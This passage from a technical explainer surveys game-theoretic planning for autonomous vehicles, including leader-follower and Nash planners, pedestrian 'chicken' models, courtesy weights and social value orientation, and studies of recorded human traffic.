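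Burger and colleagues replace the driver's problem with the mathematical conditions that its solution must satisfy, so that they don't have to solve it again for every candidate trajectory. This leaves one larger problem, which is still awkward to solve.

Another option is to treat the two as choosing at the same time. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of plans, a* for the AV and h* for the driver, such that neither can do better by changing only their own:

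J_A(a*, h*) ≤ J_A(a, h*) for every AV plan a

J_H(a*, h*) ≤ J_H(a*, h) for every driver plan h

Planners often look for an equilibrium by repeated best response. The software starts with a guess at the driver's plan, computes the AV's best reply, then the driver's best reply to that, and repeats until neither plan changes. Each round requires solving only two ordinary planning problems, although the process may cycle through the same plans without end. In the merging example it settles immediately, but the result depends on the first guess. The AV merges if the software first assumes that the driver will make room, and waits if it first assumes that the driver will close the gap. Both outcomes are equilibria, so reaching one is no reason to think that the driver has the same one in mind.

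One equation from Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, shows exactly how the two approaches differ. When the AV makes a small change to its planned actions u_A, its reward R_A changes at the rate

dR_A/du_A = ∂R_A/∂u_A + (∂R_A/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_A)

The first term is the gain if the driver's actions u_H stay as they are. The second is the extra gain from how the driver's best response u_H* shifts. A leader counts both terms, while repeated best response sets the second to zero.

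Fisac and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated highway where the AV started behind a human-driven car in the next lane. With the second term, the AV tried to merge before it had finished overtaking, and the cars collided because the AV counted on the driver to make room early. Without it, the AV overtook first and then merged safely. This was only one scenario, and the driver was simulated. In the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020), Sadigh describes leader-follower driving as more assertive, more efficient and, "in many settings", safer. Both findings can be right, since the benefits depend on the driver giving way. In the merging example, the AV should wait if there is more than a 30% chance that the driver will close the gap whatever the AV does.

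### Planning in layers and learning about the driver

Fisac and colleagues built a layered planner whose upper layer looks five seconds ahead in half-second steps. At each step the AV acts, and the driver sees that action and responds, so the driver does not need to know the AV's whole plan. The driver is noisily rational, as in the exponential rule described earlier, but weighs long-term consequences as well as the immediate reward. The software solves this game backwards from the last step to find V_A, the reward the AV can expect from each situation onward.

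The lower layer plans only the next half second, with a realistic model of how the car moves. It maximises

R_A = Σ r_A(x_t, u_A,t, u_H,t) + V_A(g(x_M))

The sum is the AV's total reward over the short plan. The last term is the long-term value of x_M, the situation in which that plan ends. The function g converts x_M to the simpler description that the upper layer uses, so that this value can be looked up.

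Simplifying the game makes this possible. Describing two cars in detail takes eight numbers, and with 20 possible values for each, there would be 25.6 billion situations to solve. The larger of the two simplified games had 226,800. Fisac and colleagues solved it in advance, so the car only needs to look up the answer in a table. But each type of road would need its own table, and the work still grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, which is why they considered only two.

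In an overtaking test, the lower layer alone stayed behind the human driver, while the layered planner got past. It first drove up close behind, which Fisac and colleagues call "tailgating", because the model predicted that the driver would move over. If the driver didn't, the AV changed lanes itself. They had given the AV a preference for being ahead, so this behaviour came partly from its objective and not just from the game. The AV stayed behind when they lowered confidence in the driver model by reducing β, which sets the driver's consistency, from 1 to below 0.3, so a parameter meant to describe the driver also changes how assertive the AV is.

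None of these planners learns whether this particular driver is patient or in a hurry. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, gave the AV a belief b(θ), a probability for each possible driver type θ, and updated it by Bayes' rule after every action u_H by the driver, as in the earlier example of the patient and hurried drivers:

b′(θ) ∝ P(u_H | x, u_A, θ) b(θ)

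Here x is the traffic situation and u_A is what the AV has just done. The planner can also work out when testing a driver is worth the cost. Suppose the AV in the merging example thinks there is a 50% chance that the driver will make room. Merging would cost it 5 seconds on average, so it waits and loses 3. Now suppose it can edge over first, at a cost of half a second. Drivers who are going to make room ease off 90% of the time when they see this, and the others 10% of the time. If the driver eases off, merging costs only 1 second on average. Otherwise the AV waits. The average loss is

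0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 seconds

so edging over is worth it. In the 2018 paper, an AV inched forward at an intersection in the same spirit, and active probing did significantly better than passive observation.

This approach assumes that the driver acts roughly like one of the model's types and isn't trying to mislead the AV. A driver may ease off because they think the AV's edging shows it is determined to merge, or deliberately hold firm because they recognise the edging as a test. The approach also takes a lot of computation, because the planner must make a forecast for every type and consider how each possible response would change its belief.

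Each of these games gets harder with more road users. Five players with five actions each have 3,125 combinations of actions in a single step. Many planners therefore treat a busy intersection as a set of two-player games, but then the AV may give way to someone who was already going to wait for a third person. *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph of who affects whom to pick a limited number of players. In a simulated intersection, this took much less computation than a game with everyone and led to less unnecessary waiting than two-player games.

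### Sequential Chicken

A pedestrian and a car often meet where no signal determines who goes first. Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled this as Sequential Chicken, a series of small games. The car is y squares and the pedestrian x squares from the point where their paths cross. On each turn, both choose at the same time between SLOW, which moves them one square, and FAST, which moves them two. They can't steer, stop or signal.

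*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) measures every penalty in seconds. The penalty for going SLOW is the time lost, and the penalty for a collision is U, the number of seconds a player would give up to avoid one. A collision occurs when both players are in square 0 or 1, so it can mean physical contact or just an invasion of personal space.

The value v(y, x) is the pair of losses that the players can expect from a given position if both play as well as possible. It depends on the four positions they could reach next:

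| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Car SLOW | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| Car FAST | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

The value of the current position is the payoff each player expects in the Nash equilibrium of this small game. Since both players always move forward, the series of games must end, and a computer can start with the final positions and work backwards. This takes little computation because a grid of 100 by 100 squares has only 10,000 small games. Soni and Fox's software solves its grid in a few seconds at start-up.

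Suppose both players are three squares away. If both go FAST, they land in square 1 and collide. If both go SLOW, they land in square 2, and every move from there leads to a collision on the next turn. They are safe only if one goes FAST and the other SLOW. With no way to agree on who does which, each goes FAST about half the time, and about half of such games end in a collision. The software takes this risk into account when it solves the positions further back, which makes yielding early more attractive. In the full solution, the chance of yielding on any turn starts low and rises towards one half as the players approach. As soon as one player yields and the other doesn't, the one who didn't yield is certain to go first.

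The players have to randomise because a predictable opponent is easy to exploit. If a pedestrian knew that the car would yield on this turn, the pedestrian would go. A single-turn version with round numbers makes the arithmetic simple. If both go, each loses U. If one goes, the other loses 2 seconds. If both yield, each loses 1 second while they sort it out. Let p be the probability that the other player goes. Going then costs pU on average, while yielding costs 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + p. A player randomises only if the two costs are equal:

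pU = 1 + p, so p = 1 / (U − 1)

When U is 100 seconds, each player goes about 1% of the time and they collide in one of every 9,801 encounters. Each loses 1.01 seconds on average, including the penalty for collisions. The table shows how this changes with U.

| U, cost of a collision | Chance that each goes | Both go | Average loss for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 50% | 1 in 4 | 1.50 s |
| 10 s | 11% | 1 in 81 | 1.11 s |
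| 100 s | 1% | 1 in 9,801 | 1.01 s |
| 1,000,000 s | 0.0001% | 1 in a trillion | 1.00 s |

A car that always yields would lose 2 seconds per encounter, and the pedestrian would lose nothing. The threat therefore shifts about a second of delay from the car to the pedestrian. It saves no time overall, because the two lose 2 seconds in total in every outcome without a collision, and counting collisions makes the total loss slightly higher than if the car had yielded. A passenger who meets 60 pedestrians on one trip may value the minute saved, but each of those pedestrians loses about a second. The case for a threat is stronger if a stream of pedestrians would otherwise hold up the car and everyone behind it indefinitely, which a model of a single encounter doesn't include.

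The single-turn version also makes the full game look safer than it is. It treats both players yielding as safe, but in Sequential Chicken, players who both yield keep moving towards each other. If U is very large, two players who start level collide in about 1 game in 2 from three squares away, 1 in 3 from four, 1 in 5 from five and 1 in 55 from ten. With each extra square, the denominator is the sum of the previous two. Raising U from a million to a billion seconds hardly changes these rates. Only a longer approach lowers them, to about 1 in 7,000 from 20 squares. The collisions happen because, to keep the game finite, Soni and Fox leave out the option of stopping. A real car can stop, so the model's collision rates are not forecasts.

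### Whether people would respond to the threat

The randomised solution is one of three equilibria in the single-turn game. In the other two, the car always goes and the pedestrian always waits, or the reverse. Neither involves any collisions, and the total delay in each is 2 seconds. Right-of-way rules determine in advance which of these two applies, and in a California crosswalk the pedestrian who is crossing goes first. The threat matters only where no such rule applies or where people ignore it. Fox and colleagues recognise that a car has to choose an equilibrium in real time, with no history of play against this person. They propose a selection rule called meta-strategy convergence, which can determine what the car does but not what the pedestrian expects.

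The choice of equilibrium matters even more when the players have different amounts to lose. Suppose a collision is as bad as a 100-second delay for the car and a million-second delay for the pedestrian. In the randomised solution of the single-turn game, the car goes one time in a million, just often enough to leave the pedestrian indifferent between going and yielding. The pedestrian goes 1% of the time. So the more vulnerable player is bolder, which is hard to believe. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) report that the weaker player yields more often in the full model, which is more natural. They suggest that this gives people a reason to buy large, heavy cars. But if two closely related games can give opposite results about who is bolder, a planner shouldn't rely on either without data.

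It also seems unlikely that pedestrians could notice the threat. With U at a million seconds, a car that goes once in a million encounters leaves the pedestrian exactly indifferent between stepping out and waiting. If it went once in two million, the best response would be to step out every time, but nobody crosses the road often enough to tell these rates apart. People learn how likely a car is to stop from watching it, from news reports and from years of dealing with human drivers. Their preference for gaps in front of faster cars shows that they also misjudge gaps systematically. One alternative is level-k reasoning, which *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) describes as a way to approximate limited human rationality. A level-0 player ignores the other, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 player, and so on for a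 few steps. This requires much less of people, but the engineer has to guess each person's level.

The threat is also hard to make credible. An AV normally brakes whenever it can avoid hitting someone, and pedestrians who know this know that the threat is empty, at least while the car still has room to stop. To make the threat real, engineers would have to let the car drive on in some cases where it could have stopped. Engineers accept a small collision risk for any moving car, but here they would be using the risk to the pedestrian to get the car through. Camara and Fox warn that if someone died, the law might treat the programming decision as premeditation, and the death as murder instead of manslaughter. The risk can also add up across a fleet. With U at 100 seconds, a million such encounters a day would cause about 100 collisions a day.

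### Personal space as the penalty

Camara and Fox call deliberate collisions undesirable and unethical, but argue that the penalty doesn't have to be a collision, because the equations work for anything the pedestrian would rather avoid. They mention sounding the horn and spraying water at people who block the car on purpose, but they focus on having the car come uncomfortably close. They draw on the anthropologist Edward Hall, who divided the space around a person into zones: intimate up to 0.45 metres, personal up to 1.2, social up to 3.6 and public beyond that. In Soni and Fox's test with a real but very slow vehicle, the value of U that best fitted pedestrians' behaviour was 3 seconds, which is far too low for a collision but plausible for a loss of personal space.

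A milder penalty has to occur much more often. With a 3-second penalty, both players go in a quarter of encounters in the single-turn game, and their combined loss rises to 3 seconds, compared with 2 if the car always yields. A penalty below 2 seconds deters nobody, because accepting it is better than waiting. The car also has to share the penalty. A car loses nothing by coming close to a pedestrian, so its best strategy is always to go unless its designers make it count the intrusion as its own loss.

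There is also the question of how close a car can safely come. Camara and Fox calculate two distances for a vehicle travelling at speed v towards a pedestrian's path. Within the first, the vehicle can no longer stop in time:

d_crash = vt + v²/(2μg)

Here t is the reaction time, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The second distance is the vehicle's speed multiplied by the time the pedestrian needs to cross its width. Beyond it, the pedestrian can get clear even if the vehicle does not slow down. For a car 1.8 metres wide at 8 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second and μ at 0.7, the distances are 8.7 and 10.3 metres for someone walking at 1.4 m/s. Camara and Fox call the range between them the trust zone, where only the car can prevent a collision.

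For a vehicle moving at walking pace, the calculated zone matched the size of Hall's social zone to within 4%. That makes the idea reasonable for a delivery robot on a pavement, which can come close enough to be annoying without being dangerous. But a car at 8 m/s that comes within 1.2 metres of somebody standing in its path is 0.15 seconds from hitting them, which is a near miss by any threshold in use.

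## Ways to give courtesy a weight in the plan

A planner that can predict which drivers will brake for it can use that prediction to cut in front of them. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* that engineers' choice of objective therefore matters more as planning improves. They propose adding the other driver's inconvenience to the AV's cost function.

### The rise in another driver's cost

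Suppose an AV can merge either ahead of a human driver or behind. In this invented example, merging ahead makes the driver brake and lose 3 seconds, while merging behind delays the AV by 2 seconds and the driver not at all. An AV that minimizes only its own delay will merge ahead.

The courteous planner minimises

C = C_self + λ × max(0, C_H − C_base)

C_self is the AV's own cost, C_H is the human driver's cost if the AV carries out the plan, C_base is the driver's cost in some baseline situation, and λ is the courtesy weight. If the driver carries on undisturbed in the baseline, C_base is 0. Going ahead then has a cost of 3λ for the AV and going behind has a cost of 2, so the AV gives way when λ is above 2/3. When λ is 1, the AV counts a second of the driver's time the same as a second of its own.

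Sun and colleagues tried this in a simulation of lane changes and turns. As they raised the weight on courtesy, the AV left a larger gap when it merged in front of the driver, until the driver no longer had to brake. When both cars started slightly faster, the selfish AV accelerated and cut in, while the courteous one slowed and merged behind. In a left turn across the driver's path, the courteous AV waited in the middle of the intersection until the driver had passed.

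Subtracting the baseline can change the AV's choice only because the penalty can't go below zero. Otherwise, it would take the same amount off every plan's penalty. Once the driver is no worse off than in the baseline, helping them further doesn't lower the penalty. Sun and colleagues base this on prospect theory, the psychological theory that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

They consider three baselines: the AV isn't on the road, it does everything it can to help the driver, or it carries on as it was. All three give the same answer in the merge, but they differ when a human driver wants to turn right into the AV's road and the AV is approaching from the driver's left. Suppose the driver must wait 3 seconds if the AV holds its speed, and the AV loses 2 seconds if it slows.

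| Baseline | Driver's delay in the baseline | Penalty if the AV goes first | What the AV does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV is absent | 0 s | 3λ | Slows if λ is above 2/3 |
| AV helps as much as it can | 0 s | 3λ | Slows if λ is above 2/3 |
| AV carries on as before | 3 s | 0 | Goes first, whatever λ is |

The simulated AV behaved the same way. It slowed under the first two baselines and went first under the third, because the driver would have had to wait anyway.

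Measuring courtesy against the helpful baseline can require more of the AV than measuring it against the AV's absence. In another simulation, an obstacle blocked the AV's lane on a two-way road, so the AV had to use the lane of an oncoming human driver. A third car was waiting behind the AV. With a high enough courtesy weight, the AV backed up to stop the third car from pulling out until the oncoming driver had passed. The courtesy term covered only the oncoming driver, so the third car's delay didn't count. Sun and colleagues concede that this maneuver may not be practical on real roads.

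Choosing a baseline means deciding what the other person is entitled to. In the right-turn example, the carry-on baseline is reasonable, since traffic going straight normally has priority over a car turning into the road. At a crosswalk, however, the pedestrian's wait would count as normal under the same baseline, and the AV could drive on without being counted as discourteous. The planner also recalculates the carry-on baseline at every step from what the AV was doing a moment earlier, so once the AV has begun to cut in, it may count the driver's braking as part of the baseline. A baseline in which everyone respects the right of way would avoid both problems, but it isn't one of the three.

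### One angle from selfish to altruistic

Social value orientation (SVO) is a measure from psychology of how people divide rewards between themselves and somebody else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ and give each driver the utility

U = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

At 0° the driver is egoistic and counts only their own reward. At 45° the driver is prosocial and counts the other's reward as much as their own, and at 90° the driver is altruistic and counts only the other's. At −45° the driver is competitive and counts the other's loss as a gain.

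In the merge, the rewards are delays with a minus sign. Going ahead gives the AV a utility of −3 sin φ, and going behind gives it −2 cos φ. It gives way when

3 sin φ > 2 cos φ, so tan φ > 2/3, so φ > 33.7°

Here λ equals tan φ, so the threshold is the same as before. A prosocial AV gives way and an egoistic one doesn't. A competitive AV at −45° would go ahead even if that took it up to 3 seconds longer than going behind, because its objective rewards making the driver lose 3 seconds.

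The two methods differ when the baseline itself has a nonzero cost. In the right-turn example, an AV with an SVO angle of 45° slows down because this saves the driver 3 seconds and delays the AV by only 2. SVO has no baseline, so it gives full credit for this help, while the courtesy term with the carry-on baseline gives none.

An AV can also use SVO to predict what other drivers will do. The AV of Schwarting and colleagues predicts how a driver would move at each candidate angle and favours the angle that best matches what the driver has done. It then chooses its own angle and computes a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game. In a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic, the AV waited for two egoistic drivers and turned when a third, altruistic one slowed to make room. In a simulated merge, its estimate of another driver's angle was poor until the AV neared the end of its lane and the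 two cars began to affect each other. The estimate then quickly approached the true value of 80°. An AV may therefore have to start interacting with a driver before it can tell how generous that driver is.

An AV and a driver who are both generous can also delay each other. In the merge example, the driver prefers to make room if 2 sin φ is greater than 3 cos φ, or when φ is above 56.3°. If the AV and the driver have the same angle, they agree on who should go first only when that angle is near the middle of the scale. At 45°, both prefer that the AV go behind, because that outcome has the lower total delay. At 60°, each wants the other to go first, and they may both slow down and wait. At 0°, each wants to go first.

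Sun et al. and Schwarting et al. also fitted their measures to recorded highway traffic, which tests whether people drive as if they had such weights.

### When courtesy holds up a queue

Giving way can also delay cars queuing behind the AV. Suppose each of them loses 2 seconds, as the AV does, and the AV applies its courtesy weight λ to their delays as well as to that of the driver it could merge ahead of. With one car queuing, the total weighted delay is 2 + 2λ if the AV gives way and still 3λ if it goes ahead.

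| Cars queuing behind the AV | Cost of going ahead | Cost of giving way | Weight needed to give way | SVO angle needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3λ | 2 | Above 2/3 | Above 33.7° |
| 1 | 3λ | 2 + 2λ | Above 2 | Above 63.4° |
| 2 | 3λ | 2 + 4λ | None is enough | None is enough |

With two cars queued behind it, even a fully altruistic AV goes ahead, because giving way would delay those cars by 4 seconds in total to save one driver 3. An AV that is courteous only to the driver it can see beside it would give way at a weight of 1, causing 6 seconds of delay in total, including its own. A queue in the other lane can change the decision again. If there is one car behind the AV and one behind the driver, and the car behind the driver also loses 3 seconds when the AV goes ahead, the AV gives way at any weight above 1/2.

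Sun and colleagues simulated an AV that was courteous to a single driver, and they acknowledge that it's difficult to be courteous to everyone when many people are on the road. Adding up the delays is only one way to combine them. Someone who cared most about the longest individual delay would have the AV give way in all three rows, because three people losing 2 seconds each would then be better than one person losing 3.

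### Courtesy as leaving people's plans alone

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, define courtesy by how much the AV changes what the other driver is likely to do. They compare P₀, the probabilities of the driver's possible actions if the AV weren't there, with P₁, the probabilities given the AV's plan. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

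D = Σ P₀ ln(P₀ / P₁)

The courtesy reward is e^(−D), which is 1 if the AV changes nothing and approaches 0 as the disruption D grows. Suppose a driver would keep their speed 90% of the time and brake the other 10% if the AV were absent. If the AV merges behind, these figures stay the same and the reward is 1. If the AV cuts in and the driver now brakes 80% of the time, D is 1.15 and the reward falls to 0.32. The measure needs no estimate of how many seconds the driver loses. But it penalizes any change, including one the driver would welcome.

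Wang and colleagues add a second term for confidence, or how sure the AV can be of the driver's response. It depends on the difference between the probabilities of the driver's two most likely actions. In the example, the difference is 0.8 if the AV merges behind the driver and 0.6 if it cuts in. But if the AV blocks the driver enough that they brake 99% of the time, the difference is 0.98. An AV that optimizes only for confidence would therefore choose to block the driver over merging behind.

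The planner's total reward is a weighted sum of courtesy, confidence and the AV's own interests. To show the effect of each, Wang and colleagues simulated an AV entering a roundabout, using only one of these terms in the reward at a time. The other car had access to the AV's plan and acted in its own interests.

| AV's objective | Average distance between the cars | Average interaction time |
|---|---|---|
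| Own interests | 8.74 m | 4.63 s |
| Courtesy | 10.26 m | 4.38 s |
| Confidence | 5.74 m | 5.24 s |

Courtesy looks best on both measures, and Wang and colleagues call it the safest and most efficient policy. However, the interaction time ends when the first car passes the point where the two paths cross. If a courteous AV brakes and the other car goes through quickly, the measure leaves out the rest of the AV's wait. The result shows that courtesy can settle sooner who goes first, but not that it reduces total delay.

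In these simulations, courtesy sometimes meant speeding up. When the AV started closer to the crossing point, the courteous AV accelerated to clear the way for the other car, while the confident AV slowed and blocked the other car.

### Whole streams of traffic

A queue of two cars was enough to reverse the best choice in the merge, so courtesy could either help or hurt traffic on a whole road. Two recent papers use SVO to study this effect and reach very different answers about how many AVs are needed for courtesy to help.

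Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Learn2Drive*, simulated five cars in single file. The first replayed speeds recorded in a 2016 Arizona experiment on traffic jams that form without an obvious cause. The second was an AV controlled by a neural network, and the other three were simulated human drivers. The AV's own cost was its squared acceleration, a stand-in for energy use. The cost to others was the squared difference between a follower's speed and the driver's desired speed. The network learned to drive with SVO angles of 0°, 45° and 90°.

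| Change from the AV at 0° | AV at 45° | AV at 90° |
|---|---|---|
| AV's average speed | +68% | +72% |
| First follower's average speed | +51% | +55% |
| Last follower's average speed | +35% | +38% |

Liu and colleagues report speeds rather than delays, but the speeds imply large time savings. The first follower averaged 1.79 m/s behind the AV at 0° and 2.71 m/s at 45°, which would cut the time to travel 100 metres from 56 seconds to 37. Nearly all the gain came between 0° and 45°. The AV's energy measure also rose to about 27 times its original level, though from a very low base. Longer lines of eight and ten cars showed the same general pattern.

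These gains come mostly from an odd definition of selfishness. The "selfish" AV avoided accelerating, so it drove at 1 to 2 m/s and let the gap ahead grow from 12 metres to 53. An AV that valued its passengers' time would have closed the gap even if it had no concern for the cars behind. The percentages compare the courteous AV with this slow one, not with a human driver in the same place. Training also penalised the network if its costs didn't change with the angle in the expected direction, so part of the trend was built in. The simulation does show how much one slow car can hold up a line of cars that can't overtake it.

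*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) lets human drivers respond more freely. It models a weaving ramp, a stretch of highway where an entrance and an exit are close together. Drivers in the outer lane who are going straight on can stay among the cars entering and leaving, or move to the inner lane. Each human driver picks whichever lane is quicker, until neither is. A central controller chooses the AVs' lanes to minimise the total delay for everyone.

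In the main numerical example, total delay didn't change at all until about 60% of the cars that had this choice were AVs. It then fell, reached its minimum at about 70% and stayed there. The reason is that too few human drivers stay in the outer lane. About 60% stay when everyone is selfish, but total delay would be lowest if 70% did. The controller therefore tells AVs to stay, and human drivers react by moving over:

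| AV share | AVs that stay | Human drivers who stay | Total who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 65% | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| 70% | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| 90% | 70% | 0% | 70% |

Each AV that stays makes the outer lane a little slower, so one human driver moves to the inner lane and the total remains the same. Another AV makes a difference only when no human drivers are left in the outer lane. When AVs make up between 60% and 70% of the cars that can choose, the AVs that stay are worse off than the human drivers who have moved.

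The model can also include AVs and human drivers with different SVO angles. In a second example with several types of each, delay began to fall only when AVs made up about 75% of the cars, and levelled off once their share reached about 80%. AVs that gave some weight to their own delay reduced total delay, but not to the lowest possible level.

The exact cancellation depends on human drivers always finding the quicker lane. The paper describes decisions at such ramps as almost instantaneous, so real drivers will often choose the slower lane, and some of the benefit could then arrive earlier. The delays are in the model's cost units, which the researchers calibrated on simulated traffic. The model also suits free-flowing roads better than the congested ones where delay matters most. Still, the mechanism is plausible wherever others can take the space a courteous AV leaves. In *Learn2Drive*,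 by contrast, nobody could change lanes, so a single AV was enough to affect everyone behind it.

### What a single weight leaves out

The merge example measures everything in seconds, but a driver who brakes hard because an AV cuts in may be more upset by the scare than by the delay, and fear and time have no common unit. *Learn2Drive* has a similar problem with acceleration and speed, and divides each cost by its average size in the training data. This makes the costs similar in size but doesn't determine how much each should matter. If the training data had come from rougher traffic with twice the average acceleration cost, the AV's own effort would count half as much at the same angle.

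Supporters of a weight can reply that every planner makes such trade-offs, and that it's better to write them down. Researchers can also estimate the trade-off from behaviour. Soni and Fox, for example, found that pedestrians acted as if losing personal space was as bad as losing 3 seconds. But those pedestrians faced a very slow vehicle, and an average is a poor guide to how an older pedestrian who is afraid of traffic would feel.

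Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SocialDriveGen*, object that a single angle can't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one. A selfish driver cares about their own safety and not about other people's, while a reckless driver cares little about either. Reducing both weights in the SVO formula by the same proportion doesn't help, because the same option still comes out best. Tian and colleagues therefore add the driver's goal as a separate term, written here with k for the weight on safety, comfort and normal driving:

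R = k × (cos(φ) × own safety and comfort + sin(φ) × other's safety and comfort) + progress towards own goal

Suppose squeezing into a gap gives a driver 2 points toward their goal but exposes them to 3 points of risk. An egoistic driver with k = 1 stays out because the risk outweighs the gain, but an equally egoistic driver with k = 0.3 goes because the risk counts for only 0.9 points. The formula also leaves out the other driver's goal, on the grounds that people generally can't see where someone else is trying to go.

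Tian and colleagues use this to generate varied traffic for testing AVs. The objection matters most for models of other drivers. If a car pushes in ahead of the AV, the AV may infer a low SVO angle. A selfish driver will still brake to protect their own car if the AV doesn't give way, but a reckless one may not, and the AV can't tell which it is facing from the angle alone. The objection is weaker for the AV's own behaviour, as long as separate safety limits rule out reckless plans.

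Other people can also exploit a courteous car. Pedestrians did so once they learned that the automated minibuses in La Rochelle and Trikala always stopped, and the human drivers in the weaving-ramp model do so without noticing. A planner that uses people's behaviour to estimate how much they would lose may reward aggression. If a driver who closes every gap seems to lose 6 seconds by making room, rather than 3, the courtesy weight needed for the AV to give way falls from 2/3 to 1/3. One answer is to count only the losses that the AV causes by taking someone else's right of way, so that pushing in earns no extra courtesy. Another is to give less weight to drivers who keep taking advantage, although an AV usually has only a few seconds to judge them. Neither is needed if the AV's losses are small, and an AV that loses 2 seconds now and then may be better than one that tries to deter people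 from exploiting it.

### Who sets the weight

Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the AV's angle could be a user setting or could change with the situation, for example by becoming more competitive in a merge. A passenger in a hurry has a reason to choose 0°, which in the merge example saves the passenger 2 seconds and delays someone else by 3. If everyone chose 0° and were the one merging half the time, they would all lose time on average compared with a rule of giving way.

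A company that sets the weight for its whole fleet can avoid this, but its passengers pay for the ride and the people its cars delay don't. Sun and colleagues suggest that a designer could learn the weight from human drivers or set it higher than theirs, particularly when the car has no passengers. They also warn that a model of how people drive may not be a good guide to how an AV should drive. The right weight can also depend on the vehicle's task. *Semi-Cooperative Planning in Mixed Human-Autonomous Environments* (Buckman, 2023) applies SVO to automated emergency vehicles, and most people would accept some delay to let one through.

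A regulator could represent the people outside the car. In the weaving-ramp study, a hypothetical central authority sends AVs their objectives or offers incentives for altruism. But a rule that requires a weight of at least 1 would be hard to enforce. The effect of a weight on driving depends on the baseline and on how discomfort is measured, so an inspector would need to examine the whole cost function. It's much easier to check from a recording whether an AV made a driver brake or wait for 3 seconds, which is a reason to set limits on behaviour instead.

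### Weights and fixed limits

When courtesy is a weighted term, a large enough gain can justify almost any loss to somebody else. At a weight of 1, an AV would delay another driver by 29 seconds to save itself 30. The same applies to risk if the planner includes it in the sum. Suppose a planner counts a collision as a loss of a million seconds. An automated bus that could save each of its 20 passengers one second would then accept an extra collision risk of almost 1 in 50,000.

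A risk-bounded planner doesn't make such trades, because its limit on collision risk is fixed. A rule-based planner can limit delay in the same way. If a rule barred the AV from delaying a driver with priority by more than 2 seconds, the AV would have to merge behind in the example, even with a long queue behind it. Such rules are easier to explain and check, but they don't account for how much anyone gains. The AV could still delay the driver by 1.9 seconds to save itself a tenth of a second. Several limits can also conflict and leave the planner with no permitted plan, so engineers have to decide in advance which to relax first.

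Planners can combine a courtesy weight with fixed constraints. Schwarting and colleagues make safety a constraint that every plan must meet and use SVO only to choose among the plans that remain. In the simulations by Sun and colleagues, safety is one more term in the sum, so a high enough courtesy weight could in principle outweigh it. An AV might then brake sharply to let someone merge while another car is close behind. With a safety constraint, it would reject that plan before considering courtesy. Engineers can also cap how long the AV may hold up the cars behind it, and use the courtesy weight to choose between plans whose delays differ by a few seconds.

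## What recordings of human traffic show

Courtesy weights and driver types help an AV predict people only if people drive as though they had them. Researchers use recordings of ordinary traffic to test whether people do. They also use the same recordings to measure how often drivers give way to pedestrians and how well a program can predict who is about to cross.

### How traffic becomes data

A camera on a drone or helicopter sees every vehicle on a stretch of road at once, and drivers rarely notice it. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, followed robotaxis around Phoenix, Arizona, with an 8K camera on a helicopter at 500 feet. Their software found the vehicles in each frame, tracked them between frames and converted their positions to map coordinates. Compared with hand-labelled video, its measurements of distance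 travelled along the road had a standard error of about 1.1 metres. The error in the gap between two cars is therefore about 1.5 metres, which is large when the cars are only 5 metres apart.

Fixed cameras beside the road can record one place for much longer. Cars with sensors record from street level, where they can pick up a pedestrian's posture and head movements, but parked vans block their view. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains 103,354 clips of 20 seconds each, which Waymo's cars recorded before 2021. Waymo's software smoothed each track using later frames as well as earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that this smoothing can remove hesitation and abrupt braking. Hard deceleration and close following were rarer in the clips than among the robotaxis they filmed in 2023. They acknowledge that changes in Waymo's software and differences between cities may partly explain this.

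None of these methods records the reason for a choice. Heads and hands are invisible from above, and a reflective windscreen often hides the driver's face from other cars. A driver who slows down may be giving way or looking for a parking space, and the track looks the same. Even the state of the traffic lights is often missing. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that 71.7% of the signal states in the Waymo data were unknown or absent.

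### Which driver changes speed first

In a leader-follower game, one driver acts and the other responds, while in a simultaneous game each driver chooses without first seeing the other's choice. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) looks for both patterns in 11,879 interactions between pairs of vehicles, drawn from six datasets. INTERACTION, highD, inD and rounD were recorded from above, while Waymo's dataset and nuPlan were recorded by sensors on cars.

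To find them, the software extended each vehicle's path along its lane at its current speed and looked for pairs that would need the same piece of road at about the same time. One vehicle could be following the other, merging into its lane, or on a conflicting path that crossed or met the other's from a different direction. In merging and conflicting cases, the two had to reach the shared space within 1.0 second of each other. At least one of them also had to change speed by an unusual amount:

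z = (m − μ) / (σ + 0.5) > 2

Here m is the median difference between the vehicle's speed during the event and its speed at the start, in metres per second. The mean μ and standard deviation σ describe how much the same vehicle's speed varied when it wasn't interacting with anyone. If both are 0.5 m/s, m must exceed 2.5 m/s. So an encounter that two drivers settled early, with small adjustments on both sides, would not count.

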